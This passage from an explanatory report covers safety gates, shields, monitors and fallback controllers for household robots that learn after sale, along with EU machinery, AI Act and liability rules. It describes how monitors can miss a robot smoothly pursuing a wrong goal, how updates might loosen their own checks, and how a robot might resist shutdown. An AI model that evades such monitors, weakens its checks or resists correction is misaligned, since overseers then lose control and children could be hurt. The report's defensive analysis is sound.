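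A gate can also be too strict. In an artificial pushing task in the same survey, a very cautious gate accepted no updates and a less cautious one accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, adopting every update led to better learning than using either gate.

These studies measured success at tasks rather than safety. A tidying update that misplaces knives could injure a child, while wrongly rejecting an update would only leave the home less tidy. It therefore makes sense for checks to be lenient about ordinary performance and strict about safety limits.

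The two also need separate scores. Suppose a test has 950 mugs and 50 knives. The old version puts away 855 mugs and all 50 knives correctly, and the new one 912 mugs and 40 knives. The overall score rises from 90.5% to 95.2%, although the new version misplaces one knife in five.

The following procedure combines requirements from the survey with staged release, a common practice for ordinary software:

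1. List what changed and which test results depended on it.
2. Rerun those tests in simulation and then on a real robot, with its monitor and fallback controller switched on. Record every time either one intervenes, because their rescues can make a worse policy look fine.
3. Release the update to a small number of homes that have agreed to receive it early.
4. Watch those robots for a fixed period, with limits set in advance for stopping the release.
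5. If a robot exceeds one of those limits, return to the previous version.

How well step 4 works depends on how the maker looks for faults. Suppose a new fault makes the robot leave a knife on the low shelf once in every 500 evenings. Across 100 homes over a fortnight, this would happen 2.8 times on average, with a 94% chance of at least one case. If the maker relies on complaints and owners report only 2% of cases, it has about a 5% chance of hearing of one. The maker therefore has to check for itself, for example by having the robots count blades left within reach. A staged release still limits the harm, since the same fault in 10,000 homes would leave about 280 knives on low shelves in that fortnight.

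Rolling back is also harder than reinstalling one file, because an old policy may not work with a newer memory format or world model. The maker has to restore a set of versions that work together. In earlier tests under difficult conditions, rollback succeeded only about 80% of the time. The maker should also have the restored robot check the places where the faulty version put things, since rolling back the software doesn't move objects left somewhere unsafe, such as knives on a low shelf.

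### A note, an adapter and a new model

A new memory entry is usually the smallest and most frequent kind of update. When the owner says "from now on, keep things on the low shelf", the robot can store the sentence at once without yet acting on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly of software agents, distinguishes permission to store information from authority to let it influence actions. It also points out that an update isn't authorised for use in other situations just because it is useful in one.

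Checking this note before it takes effect could take seconds. While the arm stays still, the planner works out what it would do with a mug, a paring knife, a box of tablets and an insulin pen, and a separate program compares the plans with the maker's limits. If the robot plans to put the knife on the low shelf, it asks the owner whether she meant only the crockery. Staged release across homes doesn't apply to a note from one household, but the robot can apply the note to mugs first and ask about each new kind of object.

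Chen, Feng and their co-authors found little evidence on repairing what was derived from a bad update. A note can still have effects after it is deleted, so the robot would need to record which summaries and training data used the note.

Suppose the maker issues an adapter that teaches the robot to stack mugs faster. An adapter can affect any task for which it is active, so the maker should rerun the tests with knives and tablets as well as those with mugs, and check the speed limit again. The maker can compare file fingerprints to confirm that the main weights haven't changed, instead of repeating every test with the adapter switched off. Removing the adapter is simple unless the robot has revised other skills to suit it.

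A full model update requires nearly all the tests, including tests of the monitor. *SAFECAST* (2026), a paper on detecting robot failures, builds on detectors that use a policy's internal activity. New weights change that activity, so a detector fitted to the old model may miss failures in the new one. The maker has to recalibrate the detector before relying on it.

Because release and activation are separate steps, a maker could copy the new model to every robot, activate it in 100 homes and keep the old model ready on each machine.

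### Who may change the gate

A check offers little protection if the process it controls can loosen it. RegenHarness, another system in Luo and colleagues' survey, accepts a change only if the change preserves the safety requirements, passes chosen regression tests, improves a measure declared in advance and is authorised. The updating software can't weaken this rule. In ENPIRE, coding agents improve a robot's training software but can't modify the services that handle safety, resets and verification.

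The survey recommends leaving emergency stops, workspace limits and final approval to a service that the updating software can't control. A kitchen robot could then report that it keeps mistaking a butter knife for a blade, but it couldn't remove butter knives from the list of dangerous objects itself. Each decision would also be recorded, along with the proposed change, the data and tests behind it, and the result.

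The same separation is useful among people. A team with a deadline shouldn't be able to lower the pass mark on its own. An owner could add restrictions for her household, such as keeping glasses away from the low shelf, but not remove the maker's.

The gate will sometimes need to change. A success check that tests only whether the worktop is clear becomes too coarse once the robot can clear worktops reliably. Also checking for knives within a child's reach would measure the original intent better, but dropping that check because it slows the robot would change the intent. Luo and colleagues propose that the maker should state which requirements remain the same and test the new check against outcomes the update can't influence.

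*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this idea for shields, which are programs that block unsafe actions. The method uses one batch of data to propose a new set of safe situations and another to certify it. The new shield replaces the current one only if that set is certified.

### Safety layers for a robot that changes itself

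In their September 2026 survey of humanoids, Nguyen and colleagues treat safety as a constraint on every update. Each update must keep the robot within an admissible region $C(s_\tau)$, which depends on its current state $s_\tau$. They group the safeguards into five layers. The last column summarises how far they say each has developed.

| Layer | What it does | Kitchen example | State of the evidence |
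|---|---|---|---|
| Trust region | Limits how much one update can change | Allow only small changes to how the arm moves near people | Related safety methods work on real humanoids, for walking and avoiding obstacles |
| Verification gate | Tries the candidate in a simulator or world model | Simulate evenings with knives and tablets | Available, but only as reliable as the model |
| Monotonicity | Prevents protected skills from getting worse | Check that knives still go in the block | No known humanoid system explicitly enforces it |
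| Alignment check | Compares the robot's goals with people's intent | Review a reward function that the robot wrote | Methods for learning from human feedback exist, but nobody may have reviewed goals that the robot generates |
| Human oversight | Lets people pause updates, undo them or lock components | Lock the routine that stops the arm | The closest automated example protects software agents |

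An update passes through the first four layers in order, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. People oversee the whole process, so they can reject a change that the world model approved or undo it after the robot has adopted it. ShieldAgent, the automated example in the last row, checks whether software agents follow written policies, and it caught 90.1% of violations in its tests. The survey reports no humanoid equivalent.

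The world-model check becomes less reliable as the robot's body changes and no longer matches the model. Nguyen and colleagues find that current safeguards largely overlook such changes. They suggest shrinking the trust region when the model is uncertain. After a technician fits a new gripper, for example, the gate would allow only small changes to how the robot grasps, then larger ones as evidence accumulates.

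The gap in the third layer matters most for goal integrity. According to the survey, no current humanoid system prevents other updates from degrading safety-critical skills. An update that improves tidying could therefore weaken a rarely used habit, such as leaving tablets alone. The robot still needs to forget some things, such as how its old gripper behaved, so freezing everything it has learned wouldn't work.

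A rule that no measured score may fall would be too strict. If an update changes nothing, chance alone will make each protected skill score lower about half the time. With ten independently tested skills, only about one harmless update in a thousand would pass. Allowing each update to lower a score by one percentage point solves that problem but lets a skill lose 20 points over 20 updates. Comparing each new version with the best earlier one would prevent this slow decline.

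Nguyen and colleagues also propose a safety-regression rate, which measures how often a robot has left the admissible region:

$$\sigma(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{\tau \le T}\mathbf{1}\big[s_\tau \notin C(s_\tau)\big].$$

Here $T$ is the number of update steps, and the bracketed term is 1 if the robot is outside the region and 0 otherwise. If a robot goes through 50 versions in a year and two are outside, the rate is 4%. The rate counts a version that misplaces knives every night for a month the same as one that moves slightly too fast for an hour, so a maker should also report how long each fault lasted and how serious it was. Whether a version was outside the region must also be judged independently of the gate. Otherwise, every version the gate released would count as safe, and the rate would always be zero.

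### Shields that block an action

A shield checks each action before the robot carries it out and blocks or replaces those that would break a rule. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this works for software agents in grid worlds. The program builds a model of the environment, calculates the risk of each action in each situation and permits only actions whose risk is below a threshold such as 0.01. Without a shield, one agent learned to score reasonably well but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training.

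In a kitchen, the shield could block any movement that would release a blade below a certain height. The policy might still direct the arm to put the knife on the low shelf, but the shield would stop it. This protects the child but doesn't correct the robot's goal, so the maker should treat frequent blocks as a sign that the policy needs repair.

Wang and colleagues, who built CarryOn, tested a shield on a real arm whose policy they had trained to move a carrot with nothing in the way. They then added an obstacle. The arm completed all 20 runs without contact when the shield was on, and none of 20 when it was off. By the rule for clean records, the true failure rate with the shield could still be as high as 14%. Every run had an obstacle, so the test couldn't measure how often the shield would interfere needlessly.

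Their simulated results reveal more about the cost. They compared their shield with a rival, VLSA, on a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT:

| Outcome | With VLSA | With CarryOn's shield |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a safety constraint | 42.0% | 17.2% |
| Finished without a violation | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Neither | 45.7% | 68.0% |

The last row is the remainder. Violations fell by about 25 percentage points, but clean completions rose by only 2.5, so most of the reduction came from episodes in which the robot did no harm but didn't finish the task. Leaving a task unfinished is better than hitting someone's hand, but it would become annoying when the robot is only putting away mugs.

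### Monitors and false alarms

A monitor checks for signs that something is going wrong and, if it finds any, stops the robot or calls for help. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes one that gives a VLA's behaviour a failure score at each moment. The alarm threshold is based on a separate set of successful runs and varies over the course of a task, since a score that is normal during a difficult grasp might indicate a problem while the arm is carrying a mug across the room.

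The method, called conformal prediction, lets the maker choose the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ in advance. In simplified form, the maker measures the furthest that each of $n$ successful runs departs from normal, ranks these departures from smallest to largest, and sets the alarm threshold at rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$. With 99 runs and $\alpha$ at 5%, this is the 95th. A new successful run then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm, if conditions haven't changed.

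For a robot that does 20 tasks a day, that could mean a false alarm every day. Reducing the rate to one in 1,000 tasks, or one every 50 days, requires at least 999 successful runs for calibration. A higher threshold also makes the monitor miss more failures or catch them later.

This guarantee weakens in a kitchen unlike those used for calibration. *SAFECAST* studies whether training and calibrating detectors with deliberately altered examples makes them more reliable after such a shift. No published study appears to have counted a monitor's false alarms over months in real homes. The closest figure comes from StateGuard, the gate for software agents' memories, which undid roughly half of the harmless changes.

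These monitors may also be better at detecting clumsiness than a wrong goal. *FailureSpot* marked a failure when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object, getting stuck or moving at random. A robot that smoothly puts the knife on the low shelf does none of these things. Another monitor in the comparison measures disagreement between successive predictions of the robot's next movements, but there may be very little disagreement when a robot heads steadily for the wrong shelf. A maker therefore also needs a check on where objects end up.

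### Controllers that take over

When a shield or monitor detects danger, the robot needs a safer action to take. The Neural Simplex Architecture, which Luo and colleagues review, pairs a learned controller with a simpler one. If the learned controller issues a potentially unsafe command, the simpler one takes over. The system then retrains the learned controller and later returns control to it. Its developers tested it in case studies of a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

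A simple controller is easier for engineers to check because it has fewer jobs. If a kitchen arm is holding a knife, the controller might keep hold of it, stop and call the owner. Putting the knife on the nearest surface would be a poor fallback, since that could be the low shelf. A two-legged robot needs a different fallback because it may fall if it simply stops. SafeFall, a system in Nguyen and colleagues' survey, predicts when a fall has become unavoidable and moves the robot to reduce the damage. Its developers tested it on a full-size humanoid by pulling it over with ropes at 3 metres per second.

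The fallback also has to start in time. In their survey of VLA safety, Li and colleagues warn that a delay can make a correct safety decision useless. If an arm moves at 50 centimetres per second and a check takes 0.4 seconds, the arm travels 20 centimetres before the check finishes. Fast checks on distance and speed therefore have to run on the robot, while a slower model can judge whether the overall plan makes sense.

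### Shields based on an owner's preferences

A shield can also enforce what an owner wants. Chen, Shah and Bobu, in *Interpretable Human-in-the-Loop In-Context Preference Learning Via Preference Boundaries*, propose wrapping such a system around a trained policy without changing its weights. They write each preference as a boundary,

$$b = (\phi(s), h, d),$$

where $\phi(s)$ is some property of the situation, $h$ a threshold and $d$ the permitted side of it. For example, the property might be a glass's height above the floor, with a threshold of 120 centimetres and "above" as the permitted direction. When the owner's grandson grows taller, she only has to raise the threshold.

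In one method, a language model proposes five preferences that might explain a correction, and a person chooses the closest. In three small tests with GPT-4o and no robot, accuracy was higher than with another method, rising from 20% to 75% for arranging books, from 56% to 75% for sorting laundry and from 37% to 67% for matching stationery. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the person's choice provided information that the other method didn't have.

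GPT-4o wrote a program that correctly scored a red book higher beside other red books than beside blue ones, but it couldn't write one that separated permitted placements from forbidden ones. This is the ability a shield needs most, because it has to make that distinction every time. Until this works reliably, the method seems better suited to advising the robot on where to put mugs than to keeping medicines out of reach.

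Developers can also infer people's preferences from recorded behaviour. *EvoPlan* (2026) extracted 17 rules from recordings of people steering robots along pavements, then used the rules as a shield for two navigation policies that had not been trained on them. The shield removed the most unsafe episodes with both policies. Rules learned this way describe what people usually do, so a maker would still have to decide whether those habits are safe enough to enforce.

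### Blind spots, usefulness and privacy

A monitor or shield can't protect against a hazard that its sensors or rules don't cover. If the vision system doesn't recognise a mandoline as a blade, a rule about blades won't apply to it. A second check helps only if it catches some hazards that the first one misses. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous objects would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but they could still miss 10% if both relied on the same camera label.

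A maker can reduce this problem by having the robot treat unfamiliar objects cautiously and ask before moving them. The maker can also supplement the camera with a weight sensor or occasional inspections by a person. Records of what residents undo can reveal faults that nobody thought to define.

An overly cautious robot that asks about every unfamiliar jar will soon seem useless. A badly designed shield can make a robot even less useful. In grid-world tests, *Follow the STARs* (2025) added duties to trained robots, such as returning repeatedly to a certain area. With a simple shield, the robot wandered and reached the area only by accident. The paper's own method guided it there while taking account of its original job.

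Strict limits on blades and medicines still leave the robot free to adapt in other ways, as Silver and colleagues' planner shows. Guardrails can even help a robot do more useful work. In GLIDE, researchers used guardrails to filter commands while collecting robot data, and most attempts succeeded, whereas few did without the guardrails.

Privacy is harder to protect, because a monitor that can recognise tablets on a shelf can also record who takes them. Running the monitor on the robot avoids sending video to the maker. During a staged release, the robot could report only its software version, how many tasks it did and how often its shield blocked a blade. This data could show that an update made things worse, but often wouldn't be enough to explain why. The robot could then ask the owner to review a short clip and decide whether to send it.

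The maker should ask for separate consent to train on such clips, since someone who shares a recording of a dangerous mistake hasn't necessarily agreed to let it be used to teach other robots. If many families with children decline to share anything, the maker will have less evidence about the homes where a misplaced knife is most dangerous. It could partly make up for this by paying volunteers to test updates in furnished flats, without filming everyone else.

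## What law and standards require, and who may set the limits

So far, makers have mostly decided for themselves how to check what a robot learns after sale, but European Union law will soon require some of these checks. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets rules for machines whose behaviour evolves. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also covers systems that keep learning, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the Act applies to machinery. A new product liability directive affects who pays when a robot injures someone.

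| Date | What changes in the EU |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 9 December 2026 | Products that reach the market after this date fall under the new liability rules |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules start for a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification |
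| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start for AI in regulated products; similar rules for machinery must apply by now |

No court has yet interpreted the Machinery Regulation's rules on learning, so what follows is partly a reading of the text.

### Whether a home robot counts as machinery

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so the regulation doesn't apply to it if it is also a household appliance for domestic use.

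The regulation doesn't define "household appliance". A robot vacuum cleaner presumably is one. A humanoid that makes beds and opens the door to guests is harder to classify, and its maker might prefer the exclusion. The EU's general product safety rules would still apply to an excluded robot. They require makers to consider a product's ability to learn, but are much less detailed on this than the regulation. The discussion below assumes that the robot counts as machinery.

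### Rules for a machine that learns

Before sale, the maker must assess the robot's risks, including foreseeable hazards from the way it is meant to evolve. The maker also sets the limits of the robot's safety functions. The control system must prevent both the robot and any operator from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. This requirement explicitly covers the robot's learning phase. An operator is anyone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so the term includes the owner and probably a guest who gives the robot orders.

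In the kitchen, the owner may tell the robot to keep things on the low shelf, but the robot mustn't turn this into a rule that covers knives. It also mustn't write itself a note such as "don't ask before moving things" if the note could lead it to leave tablets within a child's reach. This requirement is close to the first part of goal integrity, keeping to safety limits. It doesn't protect the owner's intent in general. For example, it doesn't apply if a guest persuades the robot to take the mugs to the garage every night, because nobody is in danger.

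It is less clear whether the regulation covers the danger from a knife left on a shelf. Many of its requirements concern the machine's own moving parts, or objects that it might drop or throw, but a child could cut himself on the knife an hour after the robot has left the room. The regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury, which seems broad enough to cover this case, but a maker could argue that the hazard is the knife and not the robot.

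Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within their "defined task and movement space". The movement space is easy to define, for example as every room except the bathroom. The task is harder to define, and how much the requirement limits the robot depends on how precisely the maker describes it. A task defined as "household chores" covers almost anything the robot does with a knife. Defining it as putting crockery where the owner asks and blades in the block would rule out putting a knife on the low shelf.

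The regulation requires two kinds of record. The robot must be able to record data about the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must cover five years after each upload. Because both records exist only to let the maker demonstrate compliance if an authority asks, the regulation gives the owner no right to read them. The one-year record may also omit the planner's decision to put tablets on the low shelf if a separate shield monitors for blades and the planner is not part of the safety system.

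Owners do benefit from another requirement, that the robot identify the installed software it needs to operate safely and make this information easily accessible at all times. It must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration, whether or not they were legitimate. Where relevant, it must be able to communicate what it is going to do and why. A VLA that outputs only movements can't produce such an explanation, but a planner built on a language model can, although the explanation may not give the real reason for the action.

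Finally, the machine must be correctable at all times so that it stays safe, and nothing may prevent it from stopping after a stop command. Research on corrigibility has found this hard to guarantee for an agent that can reason about its own shutdown. For today's robots, a stop button and a way to reinstall earlier software largely meet these requirements.

### Who checks the maker's claims

Under the Machinery Regulation, a maker can assess most machinery itself, but an independent body must assess any self-evolving system that is based on machine learning and performs a safety function. One example would be a camera system that learns to recognise children and stops the robot's arm near them. The independent body assesses only that system.

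This gives makers a reason to keep safety functions out of the parts that learn. A fixed program that stops the arm from releasing a blade below a certain height is easier to check, and it doesn't trigger the outside assessment on its own. Keeping the two separate is probably good engineering, and it resembles the planner described earlier that separates the maker's constraints from the owner's preferences. But then no outsider has to examine the learned policy that chooses the shelf.

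### When someone else becomes the manufacturer

A change to a machine is a "substantial modification" under the regulation if it is made after the machine has reached the market or entered service, the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new conformity assessment.

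A non-professional owner who makes the change to her own robot for her own use is exempt. The table applies these rules to some likely cases, assuming the heavier arm needs extra measures to stop the robot falling over.

| Change | Substantial modification? | Who has the manufacturer's duties for it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner dictates a new shelf rule | Probably not, because the maker planned for this | The maker |
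| The maker sends a tidying update it had planned | No | The maker |
| A repair firm fits a heavier arm that the maker didn't plan for | Yes | The repair firm |
| The owner fits the same arm for her own use | Yes | Not the owner |
| A childminder fits it to a robot she uses at work | Yes | Probably the childminder |
| A shop adds its own skill before selling the robot | It needn't be | The shop, if the skill might affect compliance |

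The last row reflects a stricter rule for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

The definition of a substantial modification fits physical changes, such as a heavier arm, better than changes to a robot's goals. Suppose a technician deletes the rule about blades from the planner's instructions. The maker didn't plan this, and it creates a new hazard. But if restoring the rule would remove the hazard, the change may not require a new protective device, so it might not be a substantial modification. The definition could therefore cover an arm that makes the robot top-heavy but miss a deletion that leads it to leave a knife within a child's reach.

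The owner's exemption covers only the manufacturer's duties. She could still be liable under national law if her alteration hurts a visitor.

### Learning that the maker planned

The AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification" for changes that the provider of an AI system (roughly, its maker) did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after such a change. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a passage that explains the Act, changes that come from a system's continued learning are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and had them assessed. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, adds that the technical documentation must describe them.

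A maker could meet this condition for a narrow kind of learning. If a robot learns which of four shelves to use for each of six kinds of crockery, testers can try all 24 possible placements before sale. If one choice affects another, for instance by overloading a shelf, they can simulate all $4^6$, or 4,096, combinations. But if the plan says only that "the robot will adapt to the household", nobody can list the changes it allows, so an assessor probably could not check them in advance.

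Other companies can also change a system's legal status. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that a system can move into a higher risk category when someone, possibly a third party, adapts it to a new purpose. It describes this as especially difficult for general-purpose and agentic systems, because their intended purpose is harder to identify. For example, a tidying robot might change category if a care company reprogrammed it to hand out medicines.

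The Omnibus then removed most of this for machinery. It moved the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, so only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 43, apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated, because the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These are to reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

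The list of articles to carry over doesn't include Article 43 either. Unless the Commission goes beyond that list, the treatment of planned learning in a robot will depend on the Machinery Regulation's own definition, under which the only test is whether the manufacturer foresaw or planned the change. The duty to assess foreseeable hazards from the robot's evolution partly makes up for the absence of Article 43, but it doesn't require the manufacturer to specify each change in advance.

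The Omnibus also redefined "safety component", which affects which AI systems count as high-risk. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. According to a recital, systems meant only for convenience, automation or user assistance have no safety function. A tidying planner would therefore fail the first test, but it might meet the second, since a planner that puts medicine tablets on the low shelf endangers a child. Makers and authorities could easily disagree about whether it qualifies.

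A robot that is exempt from the Machinery Regulation as a household appliance might be more directly subject to the AI Act than one that is not exempt. The Omnibus removed machinery from the group of products to which the Act's high-risk rules apply directly, but kept radio equipment in it. Those rules could therefore apply directly to the exempt robot as radio equipment, if its AI meets the other conditions.

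In the meantime, makers have little detailed guidance. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French occupational-risk body, noted in August that harmonised machinery standards covering AI were not yet available. A maker that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Until such standards exist for machinery, makers may rely on those adopted under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks under current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to also consider the state of science and technology.

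### Paying for what a robot learned

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. According to a summary by the European Parliament, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. A company that sells a tidying skill could therefore be liable for it, as could the company that built the robot.

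Suppose a robot puts a box of tablets on the low shelf and a visitor's child swallows some. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, to establish liability the injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless.

When a court decides whether the robot was defective, it must consider the robot's ability to keep learning or gain new features after sale. The maker can therefore be liable even if the robot picked up the habit in the family's kitchen. It can also be liable if the robot was safe when sold but a later update under the maker's control caused the defect. The family may still struggle to prove what happened inside the software. Under the directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, can presume that a product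 was defective.

A product can also be defective because it lacks updates needed for safety, if the maker controlled those updates, so a maker can't avoid liability by never updating its robots. If a maker learns during a staged release that an older version leaves knives on low shelves, it has a financial reason to repair that version in every home. The maker may owe less compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

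The threat of liability works only while there is a company to sue. When a company like Moxie's maker closes, its former customers may have a valid claim but nobody to pay it.

### Car updates, robot standards and other countries

Cars already have a law on software updates, UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020. It requires a manufacturer to run a management system for updates and have an authority audit it. The manufacturer must identify the software versions that matter for a vehicle's approval and work out before each release whether the update affects them. It must also check that the update suits the cars that will receive it and tell users what will change. If installation fails, the car must return to its previous software version or go into a safe state.

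The regulation doesn't bind robot makers, but much of it would suit them, since it resembles the update gate described earlier. It wouldn't be enough by itself, because it covers only software that the manufacturer sends, and a home robot can also change in response to something its owner says. An audit of how a company manages updates also doesn't establish how the updated robot will behave, such as where it will put the knives.

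The main international safety standard for home robots is ISO 13482, published in 2014, years before anyone sold a robot controlled by a VLA. It covers personal care robots, including mobile servants, and deals with hazards such as collisions, falls and wrong autonomous decisions. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. ISO has been working on a revision for service robots more generally.

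The United States has no federal process for approving home robots before sale. Companies must report dangerous defects in consumer products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall, and injured people can sue under state law. Car makers face a similar system, and the recalls over rolling stops show that it can force software changes after sale. But such a system depends on somebody noticing the fault. In China, product quality law makes producers liable for defects, and a recommended national standard, GB/T 36530, adopts the 2014 ISO text and so has the same gap on learning.

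### The case for letting the owner decide

Suppose the owner uses a wheelchair, lives alone and can reach only the low shelf. A limit that stops the robot putting any blade on that shelf also keeps her paring knife out of reach, so she can't prepare a meal without help. She is an adult and may keep her knives wherever she likes. Few people would object if a carer put the knife there at her request, so it is hard to justify letting a company that has never met her overrule her choice.

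She can also argue from privacy. A maker could relax the limit when no child is present, but the robot would then have to keep checking who is at home. A fixed limit needs no such surveillance. Makers will therefore find that protecting her independence makes it harder to protect her privacy, and vice versa.

The Machinery Regulation gives owners some freedom to change the robots they buy, because it doesn't treat them as manufacturers if they alter a robot for their own use. The maker, however, must build the control system so that ordinary settings can't make the robot hazardous. In effect, owners may rewrite the software if they know how, but the maker shouldn't offer them a setting that does the same. This favours owners with technical skills, who may not have the best reasons for changing the robot.

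Owners also have reason to distrust some limits. A company could block rival skills or independent repairs and claim it was for safety. When a maker closes, an owner who can change the software may be the only person able to keep the robot working.

### The case for fixed limits

A child or a visitor hasn't agreed to any of the owner's settings. Suppose the owner's grandson visits every Sunday and she remembers to restore the limit 95% of the time. He would still spend two or three Sundays a year in a flat where the robot treats the low shelf as a place for knives. She would probably remember putting a knife there herself, but the robot does it when she isn't looking.

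The maker also has a reason to insist on limits, because it may have to pay for injuries. A contract with the owner can't remove the maker's liability to an injured visitor, and under the directive it can't remove liability to the owner either. If the law moved responsibility to owners who loosen a limit, makers would probably offer more choice. But compensation for an injured child would then depend on whether the owner had money or insurance. People who want more owner control need to address this problem, perhaps through compulsory insurance for altered robots.

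Philosophers and lawyers have had a similar argument about self-driving cars. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed an "ethical knob" that would let a passenger choose how the car weighs lives in an unavoidable crash, from putting others first to putting the passenger first. Gogoll and Müller (2017) objected that if everyone could choose, people would tend to protect themselves and everyone would be less safe, so they favoured one setting for all cars.

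The objection applies only partly to homes. One household's knives don't make the neighbours' kitchen more dangerous, so owners have no reason to compete to be the most selfish. But the arrangement is still unfair to visitors, because they bear a risk that somebody else chose.

A sensible division of authority would depend on who could get hurt. The owner could decide how hard the robot grips her own arm when it helps her stand, within the hardware's safe range, but she couldn't remove a limit that protects a child. For the owner in the wheelchair, the robot could keep the knife in a low drawer with a lock she can open, which meets her need without leaving the knife exposed.

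The Machinery Regulation already allows a machine to have several operating modes with different protective measures, and to restrict some functions to certain categories of operator. A maker could offer a mode for homes without children that only the identified owner can select, with a locked drawer as the substitute protection. The robot could leave this mode after a week unless the owner confirmed it. This works only if the robot can reliably recognise the owner, which is still a weak point.

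### What people say they want

The best-known survey evidence again concerns cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. Most approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, and wanted others to buy them, but they preferred a car that protected its passengers for their own use. They also disliked the idea of the government enforcing the sacrifice. People may similarly want strict limits on robots in the homes their children visit, but more freedom with their own robots.

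In a 2012 European Commission survey of 26,751 people about robots in general, 60% wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly people and people with disabilities. Few respondents are likely to have had a robot that did more than vacuum, so the result may no longer hold. Participants in *Is it always watching?* were interested in parental controls, which is more relevant to a home, though their interest mostly concerned data.

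None of this settles how much control owners should have. Surveys can measure what buyers want, but they leave out toddlers, who are among the people most at risk from a badly configured robot. Opinions could also change quickly once people have lived with one for a year.

### What makers can prove today

A maker can satisfy some of the legal requirements with ordinary engineering. Others ask for more than present tests can establish.

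| Requirement | What a maker can show | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the movement space | The robot stops at the edge of forbidden rooms | Whether its sense of position is right in an unfamiliar home |
| Stay within the defined task | Results of staged trials | Behaviour in situations nobody staged |
| Block hazardous rule changes | A filter rejects a list of dangerous rules | Harmless-sounding rules that become dangerous later |
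| Record safety decisions | Logs from the monitor and shield | Why a learned policy chose a movement |
| Allow correction at all times | The stop button works and old software reinstalls | Whether retraining removes one habit and leaves the rest |
| Identify the installed software | A list of versions with their fingerprints | How those versions behave |

The requirement to block rule changes is the most demanding, because it covers any change that *could* lead to a hazardous situation, and even a long series of trials without one can't show that it could never happen. Where the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the regulation requires the maker only to come as close to it as possible. A maker that has a fixed shield against releasing blades at low height, and tests that limit, would be in a better position than one that only instructs its planner to be careful.

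If a machine meets every requirement but still presents a risk, national authorities can order the maker to remove the risk or recall the product. This matters for robots that follow their limits correctly when those limits were too loose from the start, as Tesla's cars did at stop signs.

The authorities' powers fit older software better than neural networks. They can obtain source code or programming logic from the maker's technical documentation by making a reasoned request, if they need it to check compliance. The regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand, which doesn't describe the millions of numbers in a VLA. An inspector would have to test the robot to find out, for example, where it puts a paring knife.
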